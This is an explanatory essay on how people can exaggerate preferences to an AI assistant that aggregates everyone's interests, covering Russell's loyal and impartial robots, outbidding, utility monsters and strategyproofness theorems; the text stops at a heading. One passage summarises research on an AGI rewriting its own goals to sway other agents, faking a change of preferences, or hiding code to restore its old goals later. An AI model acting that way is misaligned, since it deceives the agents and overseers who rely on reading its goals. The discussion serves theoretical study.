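# Exaggerating preferences to AI assistants that weigh everyone's interests

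## How an assistant can serve one person or everyone

Preference exaggeration means making a preference look stronger than it is in order to change a decision. It matters for AI assistants because an assistant that acts for several people will run into disagreements among them, and one natural way to settle a disagreement is to ask who cares more. To do that, the assistant needs to know which option each person prefers and their *intensity*, meaning how strongly they prefer one option to another. People know their own intensities far better than the assistant does, so anyone who can raise the assistant's estimate of their intensity may get more of what they want.

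Much of the research on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, assumes that serving people means satisfying their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption but explains that, under it, a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible, and a system aligned with many people does the same for their preferences taken together.

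In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) compares these designs using an owner named Harriet and her robot Robbie. A loyal Robbie considers only Harriet's preferences, while an impartial Robbie considers everybody's. Russell imagines Harriet coming home starving after a day without lunch, and the impartial Robbie telling her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. He concludes that nobody would buy such a robot, so Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. He also objects to complete loyalty, because a loyal robot would find legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson replies in his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that other people's robots would watch for such behaviour.

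An *owner-loyal assistant*, then, is an AI system that acts on the preferences of one person or organisation, within legal or other limits. An *impartial aggregator* is an AI system that chooses by adding up the preferences of everyone affected, with no special weight for its owner. One formula covers both. Give each person *i* a utility function *u*ᵢ, which assigns numbers to the options, and a *welfare weight* *w*ᵢ, by which the assistant multiplies that person's utility before adding it to the others'. The assistant picks the option *o* with the highest total

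*w*₁*u*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*o*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*).

Loyal Robbie gives Harriet a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. Impartial Robbie gives everyone the same weight, and Russell's compromise gives Harriet somewhat more weight than everyone else.

A machine can add up people's utilities without adopting a single moral code. In a reply that Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell pointed out that a machine could keep a separate model of each person's preferences, so that an action affecting only one group would reflect only that group's values. Trade-offs arise when an action affects people who disagree, and the outcome then depends on the sum of their utilities.

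### Utility functions and their arbitrary unit

If a utility function only has to reproduce a ranking, any numbers in the right order will do, and the sizes of the gaps between them mean nothing. The gaps become meaningful when a person chooses among gambles. Suppose Ana likes pizza best and soup least, and we give pizza a utility of 1 and soup a utility of 0. If she finds curry exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of pizza and a 30 per cent chance of soup, curry gets 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this idea into a theorem, which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) recounts. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

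The choice of 1 and 0 for Ana's scale was arbitrary. If pizza is 10, curry 7 and soup 0, the gamble is still worth the same as the curry, since 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, *u* and *a* × *u* + *b* describe the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*. The constant *b* doesn't affect how a sum over a fixed group of people ranks the options, because it changes every option's total by the same amount. The multiplier *a* can affect the ranking. If all of Ana's numbers grow tenfold, so does the gap between her favourite and her least favourite, which gives her ten times the influence on the total, although she would make exactly the same choices as before. Multiplying her welfare weight by ten would have the same effect. Giving everyone "equal weight" therefore settles very little until the designer also fixes the unit of each person's numbers.

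In Russell's example, someone may value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1000 and −1000, and in either case she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. The economist William Stanley Jevons had already argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to discover it. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision), held that comparing utilities between people is meaningless.

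The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that a rational agent acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities if it is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every member is. Russell adds that the proof also needs the members to share the same beliefs about the world. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should make them equal.

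So an assistant that weighs everyone's interests needs a justified way to compare one person's utility with another's. Ana's choices show how much she values curry relative to pizza, but looking at each person's choices separately doesn't show how much she values curry compared with a neighbour. In *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah says the impartial design presupposes that someone has found an acceptable way to compare utilities across people.

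Russell is more hopeful than Jevons or Arrow. He suspects that people's scales differ, though seldom by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad assumptions and refine them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience. He also suggests a common unit, such as five extra minutes of waiting in an airport. These are conjectures, and the airport unit works only if waiting is about equally bad for everyone, which itself requires a comparison between people. In 2022 Russell still listed interpersonal comparison among the open problems.

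### The assistance game

An assistant also has to find out what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled that task as a game between one human and one robot, now called an *assistance game*. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, represents the human's preferences. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the probability of each value in advance. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps these assumptions and treats a solution as a strategy for the human and robot as a team.

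Because the human and the robot share the same payoff, the human gains by making her preferences clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a human who wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items by hand while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and if she were working alone she would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot starts with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes she acts as she would alone. If she makes two staples, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate becomes 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 from her own work but gains her 4.1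 from the robot's.

She acts differently than she would alone, but this makes the robot's estimate more accurate. She has no reason to mislead the robot, and exaggerating the scale of her rewards would gain her nothing, because the robot would make the same stationery if they were all ten times larger.

The incentives change when an assistant has several *principals*, the people whose preferences it has the job of serving. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the game in which the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs while each human maximises their own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and the humans have what the paper calls a "perverse incentive" to misrepresent their preferences. People who all want the same thing still lose nothing by saying so, and a person will usually want the assistant to know which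 option she favours. But when people disagree, each wants the assistant to favour their side, and a person on the losing side may not want it to know how strongly everyone really feels.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a house and an assistant. The assistant can spend the month's repair money on repainting the kitchen (X) or mending the heating in Chloe's bedroom (Y). Ana and Ben each prefer X to Y by 1 unit, and Chloe prefers Y to X by 6 units. We assume that the units are comparable between people, so the exchange-rate problem doesn't arise.

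If everyone reports honestly, an impartial aggregator chooses Y, by 6 to 2. A majority vote would have chosen X, by two votes to one, and an assistant loyal only to Ana would have chosen X whatever Chloe said. Counting intensity is attractive here because it lets one person with a great deal at stake outweigh two who barely mind.

If Ana reports some number *r* instead of 1 while the others stay honest, support for X becomes *r* + 1 and support for Y remains 6. X wins whenever *r* is above 5, and there is a tie at exactly 5. A report of 5.1 is enough, but 50 works equally well and carries no extra penalty, so Ana does not need to know Chloe's figure precisely. By lying, Ana gains 1 unit. Ben, who reported honestly, also gains 1, but Chloe loses 6, so the true total falls from 6 to 2. The assistant has made the right choice given the reports it received. If Chloe expects Ana to exaggerate,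 she can raise her own figure too.

### Three ways to exaggerate

Ana can do this by multiplying every number she reports by 5.1, for paint, heating, dinner and everything else. Her reported trade-offs still match her true ones, so none of her later choices will contradict the report. A designer can prevent this by *normalisation*, which means rescaling each person's utilities to a common range or spread before adding them.

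Even on a fixed scale, Ana can distort the relative values of the options. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title, studies one setting in which each person's utilities across all the options add up to 1, which rules out inflation. Suppose the house could also buy a bicycle rack, option W, and Ana's true values are 0.5 for X, 0.4 for W and 0.1 for Y. If she thinks the contest is between X and Y, she does best to report 1 for X and 0 for the other two, which widens her margin for X over Y from 0.4 to 1. But if the contest turns out to be between W and Y, her report gives W no advantage, although she values it 0.3 more than Y. Her report will also look odd if she keeps choosing W over Y after claiming to be indifferent between them.

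If an assistant ignores what people report and learns from what they do, Ana can exaggerate through her behavior. She might complain about the kitchen walls every morning or refuse to eat there. Fickinger and colleagues describe a strategic person as someone who acts as if they like or dislike something more than they really do. Keeping up this act can be tiring, and if Ana refuses to eat in the kitchen, she has to eat somewhere else.

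She might even come to want the new kitchen more. This isn't strictly exaggeration, since the assistant's estimate would be accurate, but the reward is the same. A model in *Human Compatible* shows how an assistant that maximizes the sum of people's utilities can reward some character traits over others. Each person's utility is their own well-being plus a caring factor times the other person's well-being. If Ben's caring factor towards Ana is 0.5 and hers towards him is zero, the sum is Ben's well-being plus 1.5 times Ana's, because her well-being counts fully in her utility and half in his. If well-being rises with the logarithm of money, so that each further dollar adds less, the assistant divides $10 into $6 for Ana and $4 for Ben.

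Russell accepts that the kinder person typically ends up with less well-being of his own, but argues that this person would be at peace with the outcome and would even resist a transfer to himself. In the present example, however, Ben would gain from a transfer. At the split that maximises the sum of their utilities, moving a few cents from Ana to Ben leaves the total almost unchanged. Ana cares only about herself and loses by the shift, so Ben must gain about as much as she loses. If Ben hid his kindness, or lost it, the assistant would give them $5 each, which scores higher even by the kind Ben's utility function (2.41 against 2.28).

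Opinions differ on how serious the incentive to exaggerate is. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell warns that utilitarian rules can lead people to pretend to be "utility monsters", beings who feel far more joy and misery than everyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include bad incentives among their reasons against aggregating preferences at all. Fickinger and colleagues think that a good *mechanism*, a rule that turns people's reports or actions into a decision, can contain the problem under the right conditions. An assistant that serves only Ana also avoids the problem, because she has no reason to overstate her wants to it. But three such assistants in one house, each loyal to a different person, would still have to settle on X or Y.

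## Why an impartial assistant rewards whoever seems to want most

Ana got her kitchen by exaggerating because Ben and Chloe were honest. But Chloe can exaggerate too. The worry about impartial aggregators is most serious when everyone can exaggerate, making a strong claim has no downside, and the assistant has no other evidence of how much people care. Suppose for now that all three conditions hold.

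### Outbidding

In a house where people may report any number they like, suppose Ana reports 5.1, so X leads by 6.1 to 6. Chloe raises her report to 6.2, and Y leads. Ana goes to 5.3, Chloe goes to 6.4, and so on. At every point one side is behind or the two are level, so someone can do better by naming a larger number. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where nobody could gain by changing their own choice alone. Picking numbers at random doesn't produce an equilibrium either, because however Chloe randomizes, Ana can name a number so large that Chloe's will almost never exceed it, and Chloe can do the same to Ana.

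An ordinary auction ends because bidders have to pay, so Ana would drop out at a price of about 1 unit, long before Chloe. They don't pay for what they report to the assistant, so nothing makes Ana stop at 1 or Chloe at 6. If the assistant sets a deadline, the repair money goes to whichever side reports last or thinks of the biggest number, and neither depends much on how cold Chloe's bedroom is.

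Capping reports at, say, 10 doesn't stop people from exaggerating. A higher report can only move the decision towards the option a person prefers, so reporting 10 is never worse for them than reporting less. Everyone reports 10, and X wins by 20 to 10. X is really worth 2 units of welfare and Y is worth 6, so the house loses 4. Chloe can't prevent this because she is already at the limit. Even if Ben went back to his honest 1, X would still win by 11 to 10 because of Ana's 10.

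Changing the limit doesn't help, because if everyone reports the maximum *L*, X wins by 2*L* to *L*. If the limit is very low, Chloe loses even when nobody exaggerates. With a maximum of 1.5, she can report only 1.5, while Ana and Ben's honest reports total 2.

So the assistant ends up holding a majority vote. This does no harm when the majority also has more at stake. If Ana and Ben each preferred X by 4 units, X would win by 8 to 6 with honest reports and by 20 to 10 with exaggerated ones, and it would be the better choice either way. The harm comes when a few people care a great deal and many care a little. Asking people how strongly they feel was supposed to improve on a vote in these cases, but exaggeration hides how much more the minority cares.

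If the assistant expects people to multiply their true figures by five, it could correct for this by dividing every report by five. But that would cut Ben's honest 1 to 0.2, and Ana would multiply by twenty-five once she learned of the correction. If exaggeration pushes all three reports to 10, no correction can recover the true figures, because the reports look the same whether those figures are 1, 1 and 6 or 6, 6 and 1. The assistant would need other information, such as a thermometer reading from Chloe's room.

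### Averaging

People can also gain by exaggerating when they report only what they want, not how much they want it. Suppose Ana would like the living room at 18 degrees, Ben at 20 and Chloe at 25, and the assistant sets the thermostat to the mean of their reports. If each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal temperature, the mean gives the least total discomfort, so this assistant is impartial too.

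If everyone reports honestly, the room is at 21 degrees, 4 degrees colder than Chloe wants. To get 25, she needs the three reports to add up to 3 × 25 = 75. Ana's and Ben's reports add up to 38, so she has to report 75 − 38 = 37. If the assistant accepts nothing above 30, she reports 30 and the mean becomes 68 ÷ 3, or about 22.67. Her own discomfort falls from 16 to about 5.4, but total discomfort rises from 26 to about 34.3.

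In general, someone in a group of *n* people whose ideal is *d* degrees from the honest mean has to overstate it by *n* × *d* degrees to get exactly what they want. For Chloe that is 3 × 4 = 12 degrees. In an office of thirty people, the same gap would require 30 × 4 = 120. One person can therefore move a large group's average only slightly before their stated ideal passes any sensible limit.

Ana can exaggerate too. With no limits, her best response to Chloe's 37 is −3. Chloe's best response to that is 58, Ana then reports −24, Chloe reports 79, and the reports keep moving apart. With limits of 10 and 30, Ana reports 10, Chloe reports 30, Ben reports his true 20, and the room settles at 20. Total discomfort is then 29, slightly worse than the 26 under honest reports. The two exaggerations mostly cancel out, so in this case one exaggerator in an otherwise honest household does more damage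 than two opposing ones. In the kitchen case, however, exaggeration on both sides lost two thirds of the available welfare.

Ben did well out of this contest, and he happened to be able to do it honestly. If the limits were 0 and 30, with Ana at 0 and Chloe at 30, Ben would have to report 30 himself to keep the room at 20. (An assistant that used the median, the middle report, would have reached 20 without anyone misreporting.)

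### Utility monsters, real and counterfeit

Russell's warning about people who pretend to be utility monsters uses a term that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). While discussing how much animals should count, Nozick described utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total happiness, using a table with a row for each possible policy and a column for each individual. Each entry is the utility that individual would get from that policy. Under utilitarianism, the best policy is the one whose row has the largest sum, just as the impartial aggregator lets Chloe's 6 units outweigh Ana's and Ben's 2.

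Utility monsters are an extreme case of this. They get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose", as Nozick put it, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed to them. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, quotes the line with "sums" in place of "gains". The difference matters because a being that was already blissfully happy and could gain nothing more would have no claim on the repair money.

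Suppose a new lodger would get 100 units from each month's repair money, while nobody else would ever get more than 6. If her gain never shrinks, an assistant that maximises total utility gives her the money every month. If her gain halves each time, it falls to 3.125 by the sixth month, and Chloe gets her heating. Barta separates these two kinds of monster and finds the second acceptable, comparing it to giants who get twice as much nourishment from a pound of food as small people do but can eventually eat their fill. We already accept such temporary inequality when doctors treat a dying patient before someone with a minor injury. Chloe's claim on the heating is of the same kind, so an assistant isn't monstrous just because it gives way to strong preferences.

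The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that we could imagine the first kind of monster. In a passage that Barta quotes, Parfit argues that its life would have to be millions of times better than the best human life we know of, and that we can't picture such a life even dimly. Barta replies that a theory can still fail on a case that is merely possible, and that people may one day build artificial beings that fit the description.

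Parfit's point gives an assistant some protection against liars, because the assistant would have good grounds to disbelieve anyone who claimed to want a kitchen a million times more than other people do. But Ana needs to report only 5.1, and one person could quite believably care five times as much about a kitchen as another. The exaggerations most likely to succeed are much smaller than anything in Nozick's example.

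A counterfeit monster is someone who claims or displays huge gains without having them. If the lodger's gains are real, giving her the money maximises total utility, and anyone who objects is objecting to that goal. If she is faking, total utility falls, and a utilitarian has as much reason to object as anyone else. Better measurement would expose a fake, but a real monster would still get all the money.

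Nozick thought morality limits what we may do to one person for the benefit of others. Such a limit can protect people against both monsters. If the assistant may never let a bedroom fall below 16 degrees, Chloe keeps some heat whatever Ana reports or the lodger truly feels. The rule doesn't help when the housemates are choosing between two paint colours, since neither breaks it.

It is also hard to say who is a monster. The entries in Nozick's table stand for pleasure and happiness, and one creature may really feel more than another. But Ana's utility function represents her preferences, and its unit is arbitrary, so nothing in her choices could show that she is a preference monster. She becomes one only if a designer chooses a way of comparing people's utilities that gives her a very large influence.

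Who becomes a utility monster therefore depends on how the assistant compares people's utilities. If it judges intensity by signs of distress, the monster is whoever shows the most distress. If it rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, nobody can outweigh the others a thousandfold, and the nearest thing to a monster is someone who gives 1 to everything she likes and 0 to everything else. A designer who finds that one person dominates the decisions still has to work out whether the method has gone wrong or that person deserves the extra weight.

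### Changing one's own wants

An assistant that could read minds perfectly would detect every faked preference, but people could still influence its choice by changing what they actually want. Suppose Ana can raise her preference for X from 1 unit to 6, perhaps by brooding on the shabby cupboards. If Ana were software, she might do it by editing a number. The assistant now reads preferences of 6 and 1 for X, a total of 7, against 6 for Y, and it correctly chooses X.

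Whether the house is worse off depends on whether we judge by Ana's preferences before or after the change. It has lost 4 units by her old preferences, just as if she had lied. But X is worth 7 units in total by her new ones, which is more than Y was ever worth, so an assistant that looks only at people's present preferences would record an improvement.

The change is risky for her, because if she still loses the decision, she will mind six times as much. That should deter anyone who cares how satisfied they will be later, but it won't deter someone who only wants the kitchen repainted and is willing to be unhappy later.

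Ana also has to change whatever the assistant uses to compare people. Making all her preferences six times stronger would have no effect on an assistant that looked only at her choices. If the assistant used Russell's suggested unit, minutes of waiting in an airport, she could gain influence by learning not to mind waiting, because everything else she wants would then be worth more minutes to her.

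*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would want to rewrite its own utility function. It would want to only if it expected a better result as judged by its old utility function. In most cases it will expect this only if it cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

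Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI can sometimes serve its old goals better by adopting new ones, because other agents may respond to the goals themselves. Keeping the old goals and acting as if it had the new ones may then not be enough. Ana is in this position with a mind-reading assistant. It responds to what she wants, whatever she says or does, and the more accurately it reads her, the more surely a real change in her preferences will serve her original ones.

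In their bargaining example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would suffer enormously from getting less than 80 per cent, the other will probably hand over at least $80. If both had that utility function, they would both get nothing. But a shared assistant makes the decision itself, so two housemates with immovable demands would still get either X or Y, and the risk of ending up with nothing would not discourage them.

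An AGI would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed its preferences without changing them, so Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also describe an AGI that does change its preferences but first hides a program that will later restore the old ones. In the shared house, Ana would want the kitchen desperately until the assistant had decided, then go back to barely caring. Even if the assistant could read her preferences perfectly when it decided, it would find nothing false. To spot the trick, it would have to know what she would want next month.

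If everyone can do this, they end up outbidding one another again. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a teaching exercise one of them uses. Lord Voldemort destroys a hungry city's remaining food and offers to free 70 per cent of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or injures themselves almost to death, because anyone who holds back loses their place to someone who doesn't. Miller and colleagues argue that AGIs competing for survival could similarly give up almost all of their original goals, unless they agreed on a limit and trusted one another to keep it.

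This theoretical argument is about agents who deal directly with one another. They need scarce resources to survive, they all have the same technology, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Those conditions don't apply to three people deciding about a kitchen, but a milder version of the problem could still affect them. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all made their preferences ten times stronger, the assistant would still choose Y, by 60 to 20, but losing would bother Ana and Ben ten times as much.

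Political philosophers have argued about a similar case. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) argued against the idea that a just society should make people equal in welfare. He gave the example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes. Louis then needs more money than other people to be equally well off, and equality of welfare seems to oblige everyone else to pay for his tastes.

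Nozick's monster gains resources because it gets more welfare from each dollar than other people do, while Louis gains them because he gets less. Suppose Louis and a neighbour split $12 equally and each gets one unit of welfare per dollar. Louis then develops tastes that cost him $2 per unit. A rule that equalises welfare gives him $8 and the neighbour $4, so both have 4 units. A rule that maximises total welfare gives Louis nothing, because the neighbour gets more welfare from each dollar. So an assistant that maximises total welfare rewards people who seem to gain a lot from each dollar, while one that equalises welfare rewards people who seem hard to please. If a designer switched from maximising to equalising, people would have a reason to feign misery instead of enthusiasm.

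Louis ends up with more money but less welfare than before. He may accept this because he thinks a refined life is a better one, even if it leaves him less content. Dworkin points out that almost nobody pursues enjoyment alone. Two scholars may both value creative work, yet one may give up far more pleasure for it than the other. An assistant that measured only how people feel would therefore miss part of what they want.

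The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Dworkin that compensation looks wrong only when people have chosen their expensive tastes, and that justice requires it when they haven't. An assistant could adopt a similar rule and ignore any increase in a preference's intensity that the person caused on purpose. It would then need to know how each preference developed and what motivated the person. Suppose Ana takes up cooking and comes to want a better kitchen. She has cultivated that preference, but few people would call it manipulation. She might also have taken up cooking partly because she knew it would help her case for a better kitchen.

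### The altruist's penalty

Agents that can see one another's goals may reward kindness. Miller and colleagues note that, other things being equal, you would ally with whoever cares most about not betraying friends. An impartial assistant can instead reward selfishness, as in the earlier $10 example, where it gave selfish Ana $6 and kind Ben $4.

The same thing happens in larger groups. In a family of five siblings who share an assistant, each might have personal wants and also count a fraction of every other sibling's utility as part of their own. The four younger ones use 0.1 and the eldest uses 0.2. Because each person's utility depends on everyone else's, the assistant has to find five utilities that are consistent with one another. It can always do so if the fractions each person gives to the others add up to less than 1.

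When the assistant adds up these five utilities, each younger sibling's personal wants have a weight of about 1.94, while the eldest's have a weight of about 1.77, roughly 8 per cent less. If the eldest cared about nobody, her wants would weigh 10 per cent more than each of theirs. Affection adds weight to the wants of the person who receives it, so the eldest's extra concern for the other four makes their wants count for more, and none of them shows the same extra concern for her. For the same reason, someone with many devoted friends has more influence on the assistant than someone who knows nobody.

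People disagree on whether this is a fault. Critics think of utilitarianism as a coalition that everyone has joined, whose members agree to count one another's wants. They argue that such a coalition ought to encourage people to start caring about others, but this one makes the perfectly selfish member its utility monster, since the altruists help him and he does nothing for them. It also rewards people for staying selfish until they join. Someone who adopts the group's values beforehand dilutes her original wants, and the coalition dilutes them again when it averages everyone's values.

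One proposed fix is to count people's concern for others' personal wants, but not for what those others care about in turn. This barely helps in the siblings' case. The weights become 1.5 for the younger ones and 1.4 for the eldest, so hers is still about 7 per cent lower. To remove the penalty altogether, the assistant would have to ignore people's concern for one another and give everyone's personal wants a weight of 1.

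Defenders of the original sum reply that caring about someone usually includes caring about what they care about, and that a rule that ignores this doesn't respect people's real preferences. They also see nothing unfair in the eldest's lower weight. She is already partly satisfied when the others get what they want, so the group as a whole does better if the assistant attends a little more to the others. On this view, bad incentives are a problem for the strategy people use to cooperate, and they shouldn't change what it means to satisfy a group. The assistant could also work from what people would want after careful reflection, which ought not to change just because someone had adopted a selfish attitude to gain an advantage.

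The critics answer that values and strategy are hard to separate. Human concern for others developed partly through something like bargaining, under pressure to resist exploitation. A rule that exploits altruists may therefore eventually leave fewer of them.

Both sides accept that the incentive exists, but removing it by ignoring people's concern for one another can misrepresent what they want. Suppose Ben counts 0.2 of Chloe's gain as his own. Mending her heating is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units to him, slightly more than the 1 unit he would get from a new kitchen. An assistant that looked only at his personal wants would record him as preferring the kitchen, when he would rather have her heating mended.

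## What the impossibility theorems prove

Ana, Ben and Chloe could gain by exaggerating because their assistant added up whatever they reported. A designer might want a formula that still counts intensity but gives nobody a reason to lie. Economists call a mechanism *strategyproof* when nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Theorems from the 1970s onward show that strategyproof mechanisms can make very little use of intensity unless they charge people for their claims.

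### Two options

Suppose the house is choosing between X and Y, and the assistant may use any formula at all, including one that ends in a lottery. Hold Ben's and Chloe's reports fixed, and let *p*(*r*) be the probability of X when Ana reports that she prefers X by *r* units. If she really prefers it by *t* units, her expected gain over getting Y for certain is

*t* × *p*(*r*).

She does best by reporting whichever number makes *p*(*r*) largest, and that number is the same whether *t* is 1 or 100. If reporting 5 gives X a higher chance than reporting 1, Ana will report 5 even if she prefers X by only 1 unit. A strategyproof formula must therefore give X the same chance for every positive *r*. The argument also works for people who prefer Y, and we can repeat it for each housemate in turn. So the assistant can take into account which option each person prefers, but not how strongly they prefer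 it.

That leaves majority votes, votes that need a larger majority, rules that let one person block a change, and lotteries among rules like these. All of them treat a house where Chloe prefers Y by 6 units the same as one where she prefers it by 1. Y is the better choice in the first case and X in the second, so any such rule that doesn't use chance gets one of them wrong. If both cases are equally likely, honest summing yields 6 units in the first and 2 in the second, an average of 4. A majority vote yields 2 in both, and a rule that let Chloe veto X (the paint) would average 3.5.

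Even with more options, an assistant that never uses chance can't take intensity into account without rewarding exaggeration. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) give an argument for this in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose Ana ranks X above W and W above Y. If one set of numbers that fits this ranking got her X and another got her W, she would report the first set even when the second was true. To prevent this, the assistant must give the same result for both sets, so it can use only her ranking.

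### Three or more options

With two options, Ana can only support one or the other. A third option gives her a new reason to lie, because she may do better by abandoning a favourite that can't win. Suppose the bicycle rack, W, is also available, and the assistant counts first choices and picks Y if there is a three-way tie. Ana ranks X first, W second and Y last. Ben's favourite is W and Chloe's is Y. If everyone is honest, the vote is tied and Y wins. If Ana puts W first, W wins by two votes to one, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

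The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every reasonable rule has some weakness of this kind. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states their theorem precisely. Under any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one person is a dictator who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or no more than two options can ever win.

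The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Börgers and Smith (2011), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, explain that Gibbard and Satterthwaite were looking for procedures in which everyone has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do, so that nobody needs to guess how anyone else will behave. According to the encyclopedia article *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which people grade the options, so replacing the ballots with something else doesn't avoid the theorem. Gibbard's version also covers an assistant that learns from people's conduct, with actions in place of ballots.

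In the theorem's terms, an assistant loyal only to Ana is a dictatorship, so nobody can gain by lying to it.

### Adding chance

A rule could instead choose by lottery, so that a person's report could shift the odds slightly without deciding the outcome. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard studied rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option. He assumed that people compare lotteries by expected utility, and he did not allow ties in the rankings they submit.

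He gave three examples of strategyproof rules and called them all unattractive. The assistant can put everyone's ballot in a hat, draw one, and choose that person's favourite. It can draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them using the ballots already collected. Or it can toss a coin to decide which of these procedures to use. Under the rule that draws two options, a false ranking can change the outcome only by helping the option the liar likes less. But suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank X first out of X, Y and W. One time in three the assistant will draw Y and W, and the house won't get X even though everyone wanted it most.

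Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a lottery over simple rules, each of which either counts only one person's ballot or limits the outcome to two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule never picks one that everybody ranks below some other, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person by lot and picks that person's favourite. A stronger efficiency requirement, that there is never another lottery everyone would prefer, forces the rule to make the same person dictator every time.

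Allowing people to report ties creates exceptions. For example, a dictator who is indifferent among several favourites might let a "prime henchman" choose between them. Gibbard didn't think such exceptions helped much, because the rule must still be one of his lotteries whenever nobody is indifferent.

He published another paper on rules that use chance in 1978. In both papers, the rules used only people's rankings, although people needed their full utility functions to compare the lotteries. That left open whether a rule could do better by asking for those utility functions.

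### Hylland's theorem

Aanund Hylland answered that question in 1980, in a paper he never published. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) state his theorem and give a new proof in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*. The theorem assumes that there are at least three options and that each person has a single favourite. The favourite scores 1 and the worst option scores 0. The rest can take any value in between, so Ana can report that W is worth 0.9 to her or only 0.1. The assistant may use any formula to turn these numbers into a probability for each option.

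Hylland asked for two things. The rule must be strategyproof, so that no lie ever raises anyone's expected utility. It must also respect unanimity, which here means that an option gets a probability of 1 if it is everybody's favourite. He proved that only random dictatorships do both. Under such a rule each person *i* has a fixed probability *β*ᵢ of being the dictator, these probabilities add up to 1, and

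probability of an option = the sum of *β*ᵢ over everyone whose favourite it is.

The values between 0 and 1, which show how strongly people feel about their second and third choices, have no effect on the result.

Honesty is safe under a random dictatorship because Ana's report matters only if the assistant draws her name, and then she wants it to know her true favourite. If the three housemates have equal chances, the assistant draws Ana or Ben two times in three and picks X, worth 2 units. It draws Chloe one time in three and picks Y, worth 6. On average the house gets

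⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 6 = 3.33 units.

A majority vote gets 2 and honest summing gets 6. The lottery beats the vote here only because the minority has so much more at stake. If Chloe preferred Y by 1 unit, the lottery would average 1.67 and the vote would still get 2. With just X and Y available, the vote and the lottery are both strategyproof, so the house could use either. Once there are three options, Hylland's theorem rules out everything but the lottery.

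The assistant could raise the average to 5 by giving Chloe a 75 per cent chance of being drawn. But it would have to set that chance without using her report, and she would keep the same advantage in months when she hardly cared about the outcome.

A random dictatorship also never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Dutta and colleagues imagine a thousand voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and the remaining option is everybody's second choice. If every voter valued that option at 0.9, their own favourite at 1 and other people's favourites at 0, it would be worth 900 in total, while any option a random dictatorship could pick would be worth 1.

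Without the unanimity requirement, a strategyproof rule can use some information about intensity. Ehlers and colleagues describe one that gives Ana one of two lotteries. The first gives her favourite a 25 per cent chance, her second choice 25 per cent and her last choice 50 per cent. The other gives her second choice 75 per cent and her last choice 25 per cent. She gets the first lottery if she values her second choice below 0.5, and the other if she values it above 0.5. If she values it at 0.8, for instance, the first lottery is worth 0.45 to her and the other 0.6. She always gets the lottery she prefers, so she has no reason to lie. The drawback is that her favourite never has more than a 25 per cent chance, even if the whole house agrees with her.

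### Why compromises drop out

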